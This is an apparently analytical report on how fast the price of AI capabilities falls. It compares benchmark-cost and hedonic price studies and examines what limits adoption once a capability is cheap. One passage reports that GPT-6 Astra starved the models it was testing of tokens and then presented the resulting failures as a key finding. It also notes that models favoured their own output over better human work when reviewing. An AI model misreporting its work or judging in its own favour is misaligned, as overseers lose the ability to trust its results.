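The most direct method is to compare the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score at different dates. Roodman (2026) did this for the research group Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought*, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

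The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering that level of performance, and that competition then removes the premium.

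One of their examples shows how fast the price can fall early on. The price of reaching 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell 725-fold, from 30 cents a question with o3 to about four hundredths of a cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. By their count, this took just under 18 months. But they say OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, and it probably released only the smaller o3-mini that day. If the 30-cent price is for the full o3, which came out that April, the fall took about 15 months.

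Gundlach and colleagues used a regression instead of following the cheapest model at each score. They collected old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with Epoch's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted

log(cost of running the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. This transformation allows for the fact that a model has less room to improve as it approaches 100 percent. The coefficient *c* gives the change in cost over time for models with the same score. If *c* is −1.67 a year, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3.

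The main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper summarises this as 5 to 10-fold a year. The 90 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and 5.3 to 25.9 for AIME. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the estimate is a 4.7-fold fall a year, but with only 13 observations the data are also consistent with a rise in cost.

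Gundlach and colleagues also measured the frontier cost, which is the cost of running the best model of the day on these benchmarks, and found that it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The frontier cost can rise while the cost of a fixed level of performance falls. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the new best result costs ten times as much as the previous best did. The exact rate is uncertain because few models set new records, so the frontier samples contain only five to seven models per benchmark.

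*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) constructs a price index for the whole market for AI models, like those statistical agencies use for computers. The data cover 3,208 models from 86 providers, but the results for January 2025 to July 2026 rest mainly on several hundred models with both prices and benchmark scores. Official indices often follow the price of each existing product from month to month. That works badly for AI because companies rarely cut the price of an old model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

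Zhu therefore used what economists call a hedonic index, which adjusts prices for quality:

log(price per token) = *a* + *b* × capability + month effect.

Capability is a single number that a statistical model estimates from scores on many benchmarks. The month effects show how the price changes when capability stays the same. Suppose that AI models one unit more capable usually cost twice as much, and a company releases a model one unit more capable than its old one at the same price. The new model then costs half the usual price for its capability. An index that followed only the old model would record no change.

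Zhu's main estimate is that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold (a fall of 0.51 in the logarithm of the price, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89). Following each model's own price gives a fall of only 7 percent. The quality-adjusted price fell in steps as new models arrived, with half of the decline in two months of 2025. It did not fall from January to July 2026.

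| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, for models with the best combinations of price and score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A token of constant quality, across all listed models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

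### Why the estimates differ

Zhu's index covers the whole market and gives every listing equal weight, including old models that almost nobody uses and whose prices have not changed. Someone who needs a particular task done can ignore those and pick the cheapest model that can do it. Zhu tested the effect of weighting on 56 models with usage data from 2025. Their quality-adjusted price per token fell about 7-fold that year with equal weights, and about 21-fold when more heavily used models got more weight. Both figures are close to the faster estimates, but they come from a small sample and a different version of the method.

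However, Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year for one level and 2.3-fold for a higher one. These slow declines are compatible with Epoch's result because several models had already reached both levels by January 2025, and prices can fall more slowly at old levels than at new ones. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A costly demonstration reaches a new level by definition, so an average over all levels will tend to understate how fast its price falls at first.

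**Price per token or per task.** A price per token does not reflect changes in the number of tokens a task takes. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the price of an input token fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. That is only about twofold a year, though the later model can do far more. Adjusting for quality accounts for some of that improvement, but a price per token still leaves out the money users save when a model solves the same problem with a tenth of the tokens.

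In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Although each token cost roughly three times as much, the total cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months.

The price of a task can also fall more slowly than the price per token. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the price of the task only halves. Gundlach and colleagues think that counting tokens made their estimate lower than earlier ones, because the new reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 wrote much longer answers. Epoch AI had used prices per token to estimate falls of 9- to 900-fold a year.

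Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not tell whether it had fallen or risen. The main problem was that Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in July or August 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options. Zhu states that these series "cannot test" the decline that Epoch reports, so they should not count as evidence against it.

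**Period.** Zhu's index was flat in early 2026, but other measures fell rapidly that year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks into a capability index and records each model's cost per task. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calculates that the cost of reaching one level of this index fell 56-fold, from $1.22 a task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August. The article's general figure is a roughly 30-fold fall over a year, so the chosen level and dates were favourable. In a robotics test, *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) found that the lowest cost per completed step fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days that summer.

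Part of the explanation may be that Zhu's period ended too early. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, and a new model can take a month to appear in Zhu's data. Zhu left out August because that month's prices came from a different source. An earlier version of the study included August and reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year, but Zhu found that the change of source had distorted the August figure. The flat period is therefore real for the listings Zhu followed, but it is weak evidence that the cheapest way to do a task stopped getting cheaper.

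**Benchmark contamination** occurs when test questions leak into the training data, which makes newer models score higher than they should. Suppose the first model to score 75 percent on a test cost $1 a question. A small new model scores 75 percent for one cent a question, but only because it has seen some of the questions in training. The cheapest model that can reach 75 percent without having seen them costs five cents. The measured fall in price is 100-fold, but the true fall is 20-fold. This problem affects all three studies and probably makes the decline look faster than it was.

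Of the three, only Zhu tests how much leaked questions matter. Zhu's capability scale uses ten benchmarks to link older and newer models. Nine of them could be tested, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if questions had leaked. Removing those six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, but it greatly changed the distances between them, which also affect a hedonic index. Under one statistical treatment, the estimated decline fell from 0.89 to 0.38 a year. Across all the treatments Zhu tried, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.89.

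Epoch's method is the most relevant for forecasting when a particular capability will become cheap, because it counts tokens and assumes the user can switch to the cheapest model. It may still overstate the price decline for real work, since a model can do well on a benchmark without doing the job well. Zhu's index is better suited to questions about the whole market, such as how statistical agencies should adjust for the quality of AI services.

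### What makes the price fall

The cost of a task to a user is roughly

tokens per task × computation per token × cost of computation × markup.

The markup is the price divided by the provider's cost of running the model. If each of the four terms improved 2-fold, the task would become 16 times cheaper, so the price can fall very fast without any one term improving at an extraordinary rate.

**Hardware** lowers the cost of computation. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49 percent a year, which accounts for only a small part of a 13-fold fall in cost. At that rate, a 13-fold fall would take more than six years. Performance on standard arithmetic may understate how much newer hardware helps AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold.

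**Algorithms** reduce the computation needed for each token. For example, engineers can store a model's numbers with 4 bits instead of 16, so chips have less data to move. They can also use a small model to draft the next few tokens and the large model to check them together, which is faster than producing them one at a time. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token.

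**Distillation** means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Once a large model can solve a problem, developers can use its written reasoning to train a small model that is much cheaper to run. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, the cheapest tier of models in August 2026 matched the best models of one quarter earlier on most professional and agent benchmarks.

A company can also improve a small model by training it for longer than would make sense if training were the only cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training computation can reduce the computation per answer about tenfold. If an extra $90 million of training cuts the cost of a task from 10 cents to 1 cent, the company recovers the money after a billion tasks. This works for a popular capability, but one with few users may not get cheaper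 until someone makes similar models cheaper for another reason.

**Shorter reasoning** uses fewer tokens per task. Much of the reasoning in early models was unnecessary. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A developer can train a model to stop sooner, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better models may also need fewer attempts, which accounts for most of the saving in the ARC-AGI case.

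**Margins** can shrink when competitors appear. This makes a task cheaper for users without making it cheaper to run. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) separates price cuts due to competition from improvements that save energy. Shrinking margins can't keep prices falling indefinitely. A provider that charges five times its costs can cut its price fivefold before it loses money. If it sells at a loss, some of the fall may later reverse. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article raised this objection, and their figures don't resolve it because they measure prices, not providers' costs.

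Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of using these models close to the cost of running them, so a fall in their price should mostly reflect better technology. Dividing that fall by the improvement in hardware gives the contribution of algorithms, and dividing the overall fall in prices by the fall for open-weight models gives the contribution of changes in profit margins.

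They assumed that hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.43. The table repeats their calculation with the newer figure of 1.49.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Algorithms, including distillation and shorter reasoning | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| Margins | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The estimate of about threefold a year for algorithms is uncertain, although it is similar on both benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, its 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also notes that the estimate comes from only two benchmarks, few open-weight models and a short period. The contribution of margins is even less certain because it depends on the difference between two imprecise estimates.

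The "algorithms" row also includes everything the calculation did not measure separately. It combines new methods with distillation and longer training, which require someone to spend a lot of money on a better model first. Costs would therefore fall by less than threefold a year if investment in training stopped.

### Whether reasoning carries a lasting cost

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the shift to inference-time reasoning makes AI progress more expensive in a lasting way. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at many problems. According to Ord, this improves results mainly by teaching the model to make good use of longer answers. Those longer answers add to the cost every time someone uses the model.

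A company can spread the cost of training a model over all the tasks its users run. If training costs $100 million, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each task when users run a billion tasks, and 1 cent when they run ten billion. But if the reasoning for each task costs $1, that cost stays the same however many people use the model.

Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on the computation it uses. He compared two charts OpenAI published of its o1 model's scores on AIME problems. Using 100 times as much computation to answer the problems raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, a little more than half as many points. If the second trend continued, a 60-point gain would take roughly 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training computation.

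Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agreed that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by allowing longer answers, which can be expensive at first. But he argued that the expense does not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Ord had looked at the cost of models that were the best available when they came out, which shows what a new capability costs at first but not a year or two later.

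Denain also thought the comparison of the two charts was too weak to support the figure of 10,000. The charts have few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes. Better training methods can also change the trend. In one study he cites, a newer form of reinforcement learning raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same increase in computation, although at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's.

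Denain has the stronger argument about the cost of an existing capability. The FrontierMath figures come from his reply, and Epoch's later, more careful estimate of 13-fold a year is above the range he gave in February. The ARC-AGI case also supports him. The o3 result of December 2024 took 1,024 long answers to each question, which looked like an example of Ord's problem. A year later, a model could do better for about the price of a single answer at o3-preview's token count.

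But Denain's reply does not refute Ord's point about the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, so people who always need the best result face growing bills. Weather services were in the same position, and kept buying bigger computers while old forecasts became almost free to run. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. The slowdown was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, so progress depends more heavily on higher spending per answer in some tasks than in others.

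Neither side has enough evidence about the returns to reinforcement learning. Denain gives good reasons to distrust the factor of 10,000, but they do not show that the true figure is small. OpenAI and its competitors could settle much of the question by publishing how much computation they used for the results in their charts.

Denain also gives reasons why the fall in cost might slow. A model below a certain size may not work well as a general-purpose agent, however much developers distil into it. Heavily distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar problems, so the measured trend may overstate how fast costs are falling. Some tasks also need many steps however good the model is. An agent that has to check 1,000 documents can reason more briefly about each one, but it still has to read them all. Once it has cut unnecessary reasoning, further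 savings have to come from cheaper tokens.

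## Finding what limits use after an AI capability is cheap

Suppose a system can prepare a company's tax return for 50 cents. An accounting firm may still do the work by hand because the returns contain mistakes, because the system can't access the client's records, or because the partners don't want to change how the firm works. The system may also take too long, or nobody may sell a good enough model in the firm's country. The *bottleneck* is the last condition to be met, and it determines when the capability becomes usable. A forecaster who knows the price trend still has to check the other conditions, and needs a sign that would show when each has been met.

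### Quality on real work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects and, according to Scale AI, earned $1,720. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

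Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. Scale AI found that 35.7 percent of the failed submissions had incomplete or malformed files, including truncated videos and empty directories, and that 45.6 percent were not of a professional standard. Empty directories are probably easier to fix than poor design, so the remaining failures may take longer to fix than those already resolved.

Clients don't need a success rate near 100 percent before they start using such an agent. If a client lets the agent try first, reviews the result and hires a person when it fails, this saves money as long as

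chance of success > (cost of the attempt + cost of the review) ÷ the person's fee.

Once an AI capability is cheap, much of the remaining cost is the cost of checking its work. In an invented example, a person charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $25 and a review costs $100. If the client tries the AI first and hires the person only when it fails, the AI has to succeed 25 percent of the time to break even. The average cost rises to about $613 at a success rate of 2.5 percent and falls to about $419 at 41.3 percent. Making the AI attempt free would save another $25, while halving the cost of the review would save $50. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every bad result and that the client has time for a second try.

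Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this still counts as a failed task, because someone has to find and fix every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a key finding about them.

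A second round in November had a similar outcome. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who compared their prices at equal benchmark scores would have missed a large difference in how useful they were to Epoch. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so leaving review to them may not be a good way to cut its cost.

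These results somewhat understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once models can do it will always show models failing. Epoch's partial automation of chart-making is also the clearest sign that a task has met the quality condition, because the people responsible for the result have stopped doing that part of the work themselves.

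### Consistency

A system that is usually right may still need someone to check everything it does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times.

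The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The stricter score asks for the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this score. For one question that a model answered correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of the six answers, picked at random, are all correct is

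C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *c*. With five correct answers out of six, this is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The question therefore adds 83 percent to the ordinary score but only 33 percent to the strict one.

If a model had an independent 97 percent chance of answering correctly on each try, it would get 16 in a row only 61 percent of the time. The leading models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models in the test, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, where repeating the attempt and taking a vote would not help.

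Such mistakes are harder for users to tolerate because they are hard to predict. Among the 12 best models, when a model made any mistakes on a family of four questions, it usually made them on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A firm could try three similar tax returns, find no errors, and learn little about whether the model would get a fourth right.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the 85.8 percent does not estimate how consistent these models are in ordinary use. People working with pen and paper got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on a single try, which is below the leading models' scores. Their mistakes tended to be in logic and arithmetic, while visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. This difference may matter more than the total scores, because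 offices' existing checks for human mistakes, such as having a second person add up the figures, may not catch a misread chart.

More reasoning makes a model more consistent in some kinds of work. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual questions. A user can therefore pay for consistency in mathematical and rule-following work, and the price should fall as reasoning gets cheaper. Cheaper reasoning would make little difference in visual work.

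Cheap models' scores drop the most under the stricter measure. GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheaper range, was right 74.8 percent of the time on a single try but scored 25.6 percent on the strict measure. *EarthRecord* (2026) shows the same pattern. It tested 12 models three times on each of 226 questions about land change in satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions and on some but not all tries on 13. GPT-6 Luna was right all three times on 42 questions and on some but not all tries on 100. The price of reaching a given single-try score can therefore fall much sooner than the price of a system reliable enough to use unsupervised.

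A firm can check whether the condition holds by counting errors over a long run of ordinary work. A system that made mistakes in 1 percent of returns would complete 300 in a row correctly only about 5 percent of the time, so 300 correct returns are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. Equally good evidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 correct returns. The firm would also have to restart the count whenever the provider changed the model, which can happen without the user asking for it. For example, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent its users' requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests.

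### Getting the right inputs

A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, but in an office the relevant facts may be spread across an email, a scanned contract and a colleague's memory. Epoch's tasks included some of this difficulty because models had to gather context and use tools.

Agents can do a lot of office work when they are given access to a firm's accounts. In July 2026 Composio, which sells software for connecting agents to other programs, linked two models to 17 live business accounts, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Gjorgjievski (2026) reports in *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* that Claude Fable 5 completed all 47 tasks and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 completed 45. This is weak evidence about ordinary firms, because Composio chose the tasks and had already set up the accounts, whereas someone in an ordinary firm must first decide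 whether an agent may read clients' correspondence.

The history of weather forecasting suggests a comparison with data assimilation. A benchmark supplies a complete question, much as the ENIAC group had finished maps, and many firms' old files are probably like the satellite data that weather services could not use well for years. (The comparison is an inference, and neither Hong and colleagues nor Gjorgjievski draws it.)

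The comparison fails in several places. Assimilation depends on knowing how much to trust each source. Weather services can estimate this because new observations test every short forecast within hours, but a firm that finds two addresses for the same client seldom knows how often each database is wrong. However, an agent can ask someone which address is right, while forecasters in the 1970s could not get a reading from an ocean without instruments. Errors in a weather model's picture of the atmosphere also grow until they ruin the whole forecast, whereas a wrong address on a tax return doesn't change the calculations. Finally, statistical methods cannot remove obstacles such as privacy rules.

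For AI forecasters, the most important difference between weather prediction and firms' use of AI is that one assimilation system serves everyone who uses a weather forecast. ECMWF's archive likewise benefited all the makers of learned weather models at once. Each firm has to make its own records available to AI, so this requirement probably spreads adoption over many years instead of delaying every firm equally. Ready-made connections to common programs would shorten that period, but they can't supply facts that nobody wrote down.

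A firm can test whether inputs are limiting its AI system with a version of a data-denial experiment. It has the system prepare the same 50 tax returns twice, once with a folder prepared by an accountant and once with only the login and instructions a new employee would get. If the system gets 48 right with the folder and 30 without it, better access to information could fix up to 18 returns, and a better model might help little. Once the two results are about the same, access to inputs is no longer what limits the system.

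### Capacity and elapsed time

A low price helps less if the provider can't serve everyone willing to pay it. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. This exceeds the growth in raw computing because Li's measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Each unit of raw computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

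Demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* summarised in June 2026. For example, if the number of users doubles in a year, each user gives an agent twice as many tasks, and each task takes three times as many tokens because people hand over longer jobs, demand rises 12-fold. Capacity that grows 4.6-fold would meet less than half of that demand. If better algorithms also cut the computation per token by a factor of three, capacity would grow nearly 14-fold, which would be enough.

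How scarce capacity is also depends on which model a task needs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. A task that a small model can do is therefore much less likely to run into a shortage than one that needs the best model. Forecasters can check for a shortage by finding out whether a large customer can buy the volume it needs at the list price, without quotas or a waiting list.

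Elapsed time is a separate problem, and more chips do not necessarily solve it. For a single long chain of reasoning, the wait is roughly

tokens in the chain ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting for other programs.

At 50 tokens a second, a chain of 60,000 tokens takes 20 minutes. A provider with plenty of chips can run 90 such chains in the same 20 minutes, at 90 times the cost, but it can't finish one chain sooner by splitting it across chips, because each token depends on those before it. Weather models are limited in the same way, since each time step depends on the previous one.

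Some of the best current results are affordable but slow. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in measurements by Artificial Analysis. That is about $35 an hour, less than many professionals charge. O'Shei concludes that the model suits work that can run overnight, such as searching legal documents, but not a conversation with a waiting customer.

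Waiting times are falling too. In OpenAI's simulations on a computer-use test, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 percent, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 percent. Users can also pay for speed. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If all of the 45 minutes were spent producing tokens, the faster service would cut the time to 18 minutes and raise the cost to about $53.

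Whether any of this is fast enough depends on the user's deadline. An accountant with a week to file a return would hardly notice a 45-minute wait, but a bank that has to approve a card payment needs an answer in a second or two. Even the slowest few percent of answers have to arrive in time, because some customers can wait too long even when the average is good.

### Who can get access

Many firms can't or won't use a closed model, whose owner sets the terms of use. They may not be allowed to send client data to another company, or the owner may not sell in their country. Open-weight models avoid these problems. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

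The lag is longer for some skills, such as cyberattack and defence, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. But a model that trails the frontier may still be good enough for a particular job. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reverse-engineered published fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

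These lags start at a closed model's release, which can come well after the demonstration. OpenAI, for example, released o3 four months after previewing it. If open-weight models took another four months to catch up, a firm that can use only them would wait about eight months after the demonstration. This is more an illustration than an estimate, because an average lag on a broad index may not apply to any one capability.

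Cheaper AI does not necessarily narrow the gap between rich and poor users. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given level of performance, and also lets those who already had access reach a higher one. If efficiency improves tenfold, a university with $10,000 can do what used to cost $100,000, while a company with $100 million can do what used to cost $1 billion, and may find new capabilities first.

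The best-funded companies have also been increasing their spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. This is not a major obstacle for firms elsewhere that can buy answers over the internet, but it is for firms whose regulators require local machines.

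Some tasks have a fixed standard, such as preparing a correct tax return. For these, the access condition is met once at least two unrelated suppliers offer a good enough model on terms the user can accept, or once such a model has open weights and someone can host it locally. When users compete, as in trading or defending a network, last year's capability may help little if rivals have this year's.

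### How fast organisations change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI adoption will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will spread no faster than people and institutions can adapt to it, however fast laboratory research advances. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

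However, electric motors had to be manufactured and installed, while software reaches users as soon as a company switches it on. Several measures from 2026 show rapid uptake. The number of users in the table comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, the figure for American workers from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, and the rest from Epoch's *Data Insights*.

| Measure | Figure in 2026 | What it leaves open |
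|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of OpenAI's products | 1.2 billion (September) | How much they depend on them |
| Mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI | 4% in April, 25% in August | Whether authors used AI more or admitted it more |
| Biology preprints that acknowledge language models | 17% (October) | What the authors used them for |
| US workers who give AI tasks they once gave to other people | One in five (August) | How large the tasks are |
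| Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers | Doubling about every month (October) | Whether firms that pay full price will do the same |

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that work by AI agents has grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominates AI providers' traffic. It also reports that in April 2026 companies began spending more on OpenAI's agents than on ChatGPT. But traffic is a poor guide to how many people have changed their habits, because one agent working for an hour can use more tokens than hundreds of short conversations.

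Most of these figures describe people who can decide for themselves whether to use AI. A mathematician can try a model without asking permission and check the proof it returns, and programmers can often test whether the code works. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument looks too pessimistic for such jobs, since a rise from 4 to 25 percent in four months is very fast even if greater openness explains part of it.

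The evidence is less clear where many people have to change their work at the same time. The survey of American workers comes closest to measuring reliance, because it asks about work that used to go to a coworker or contractor. One in five is a large share for such a new technology, but it is well short of widespread use, and handing over one task is a much smaller change than reorganising a department. Even British forecasters were slow to rely on the computer's map, though they only had to look at it instead of their own.

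Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for the slow economic effects. If models fail most tasks by the employer's standard, organisations have nothing to adapt to yet, and use could spread quickly once their work is good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a further delay even then. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, but both predict low use in 2026, so the totals for that year can't distinguish between them.

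Adoption may also be faster in some industries than in others. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors that can get a high return from the best models, rather than from the economy as a whole. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12 percent on it, so these sectors may be the first to pay for AI without being the first to hand over whole jobs to it.

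Comparing new firms with old ones could help settle the dispute for a particular task. A new accounting firm has no established procedures to protect and can arrange its work around the system from the start. If new firms prepare most of their returns with the system while older firms with similar clients do not, organisational change is probably the bottleneck. If neither group does, the more likely causes are quality, consistency or the client's records. An established firm shows that the condition holds when it stops preparing the same returns by hand as a precaution.

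## Forecasting when a costly AI capability becomes cheap and common

Forecasters can estimate when a costly AI capability will become usable by first stating the task, its present cost and the cost at which people would use it routinely. They can then estimate when the price will fall that far and when each of the other conditions for use will be met, and combine those dates. The forecast should be a range, with a note of what would change it.

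### State the task and both costs

In his reply to Toby Ord for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain imagined that perfectly replicating the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. On his most optimistic assumption, the price would be $500 two years later. A forecast must also specify a user, so suppose a consultancy that builds such interfaces for clients would use the system routinely if each one cost $500.

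That $500 has to cover the whole job. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also involves retries, checking and human approval, and expected the total price to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. If the consultancy spends $300 on checking each interface, only $200 is left for the AI, whose price must then fall 250-fold instead of 100-fold. If checking costs $600, the job will be over budget even if the AI is free.

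The required quality affects the starting price. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tests AI agents on engineering design problems in physics. In one of its two groups of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 at $32.98 a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59. A user who needs the slightly higher score starts from a price about seven times as high. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that user reaches the target price about nine months later.

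### Estimate the cost lag

If the price falls by the same factor every year, then

cost lag in years = ln(present cost ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(yearly factor of decline),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Denain's example needs a 100-fold fall, and ln(100) is 4.61. With a 13-fold fall each year, the lag is 4.61 ÷ 2.56, or 1.8 years.

The table applies the formula to rates from different studies. One of these studies, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), estimates that the price of a token of constant quality fell 71 percent a year between early 2024 and October 2026. Unlike Zhu's main index, this estimate gives more weight to models that people use more.

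| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Time from $50,000 to $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman, cost of reaching a benchmark score | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | Top of Denain's range | 2.0 years |
| 5-fold | Bottom of Denain's range | 2.9 years |
| 3.4-fold | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, price per token | 3.7 years |
| 1.7-fold (log rate of 0.51) | Zhu, price per token | 9.0 years |

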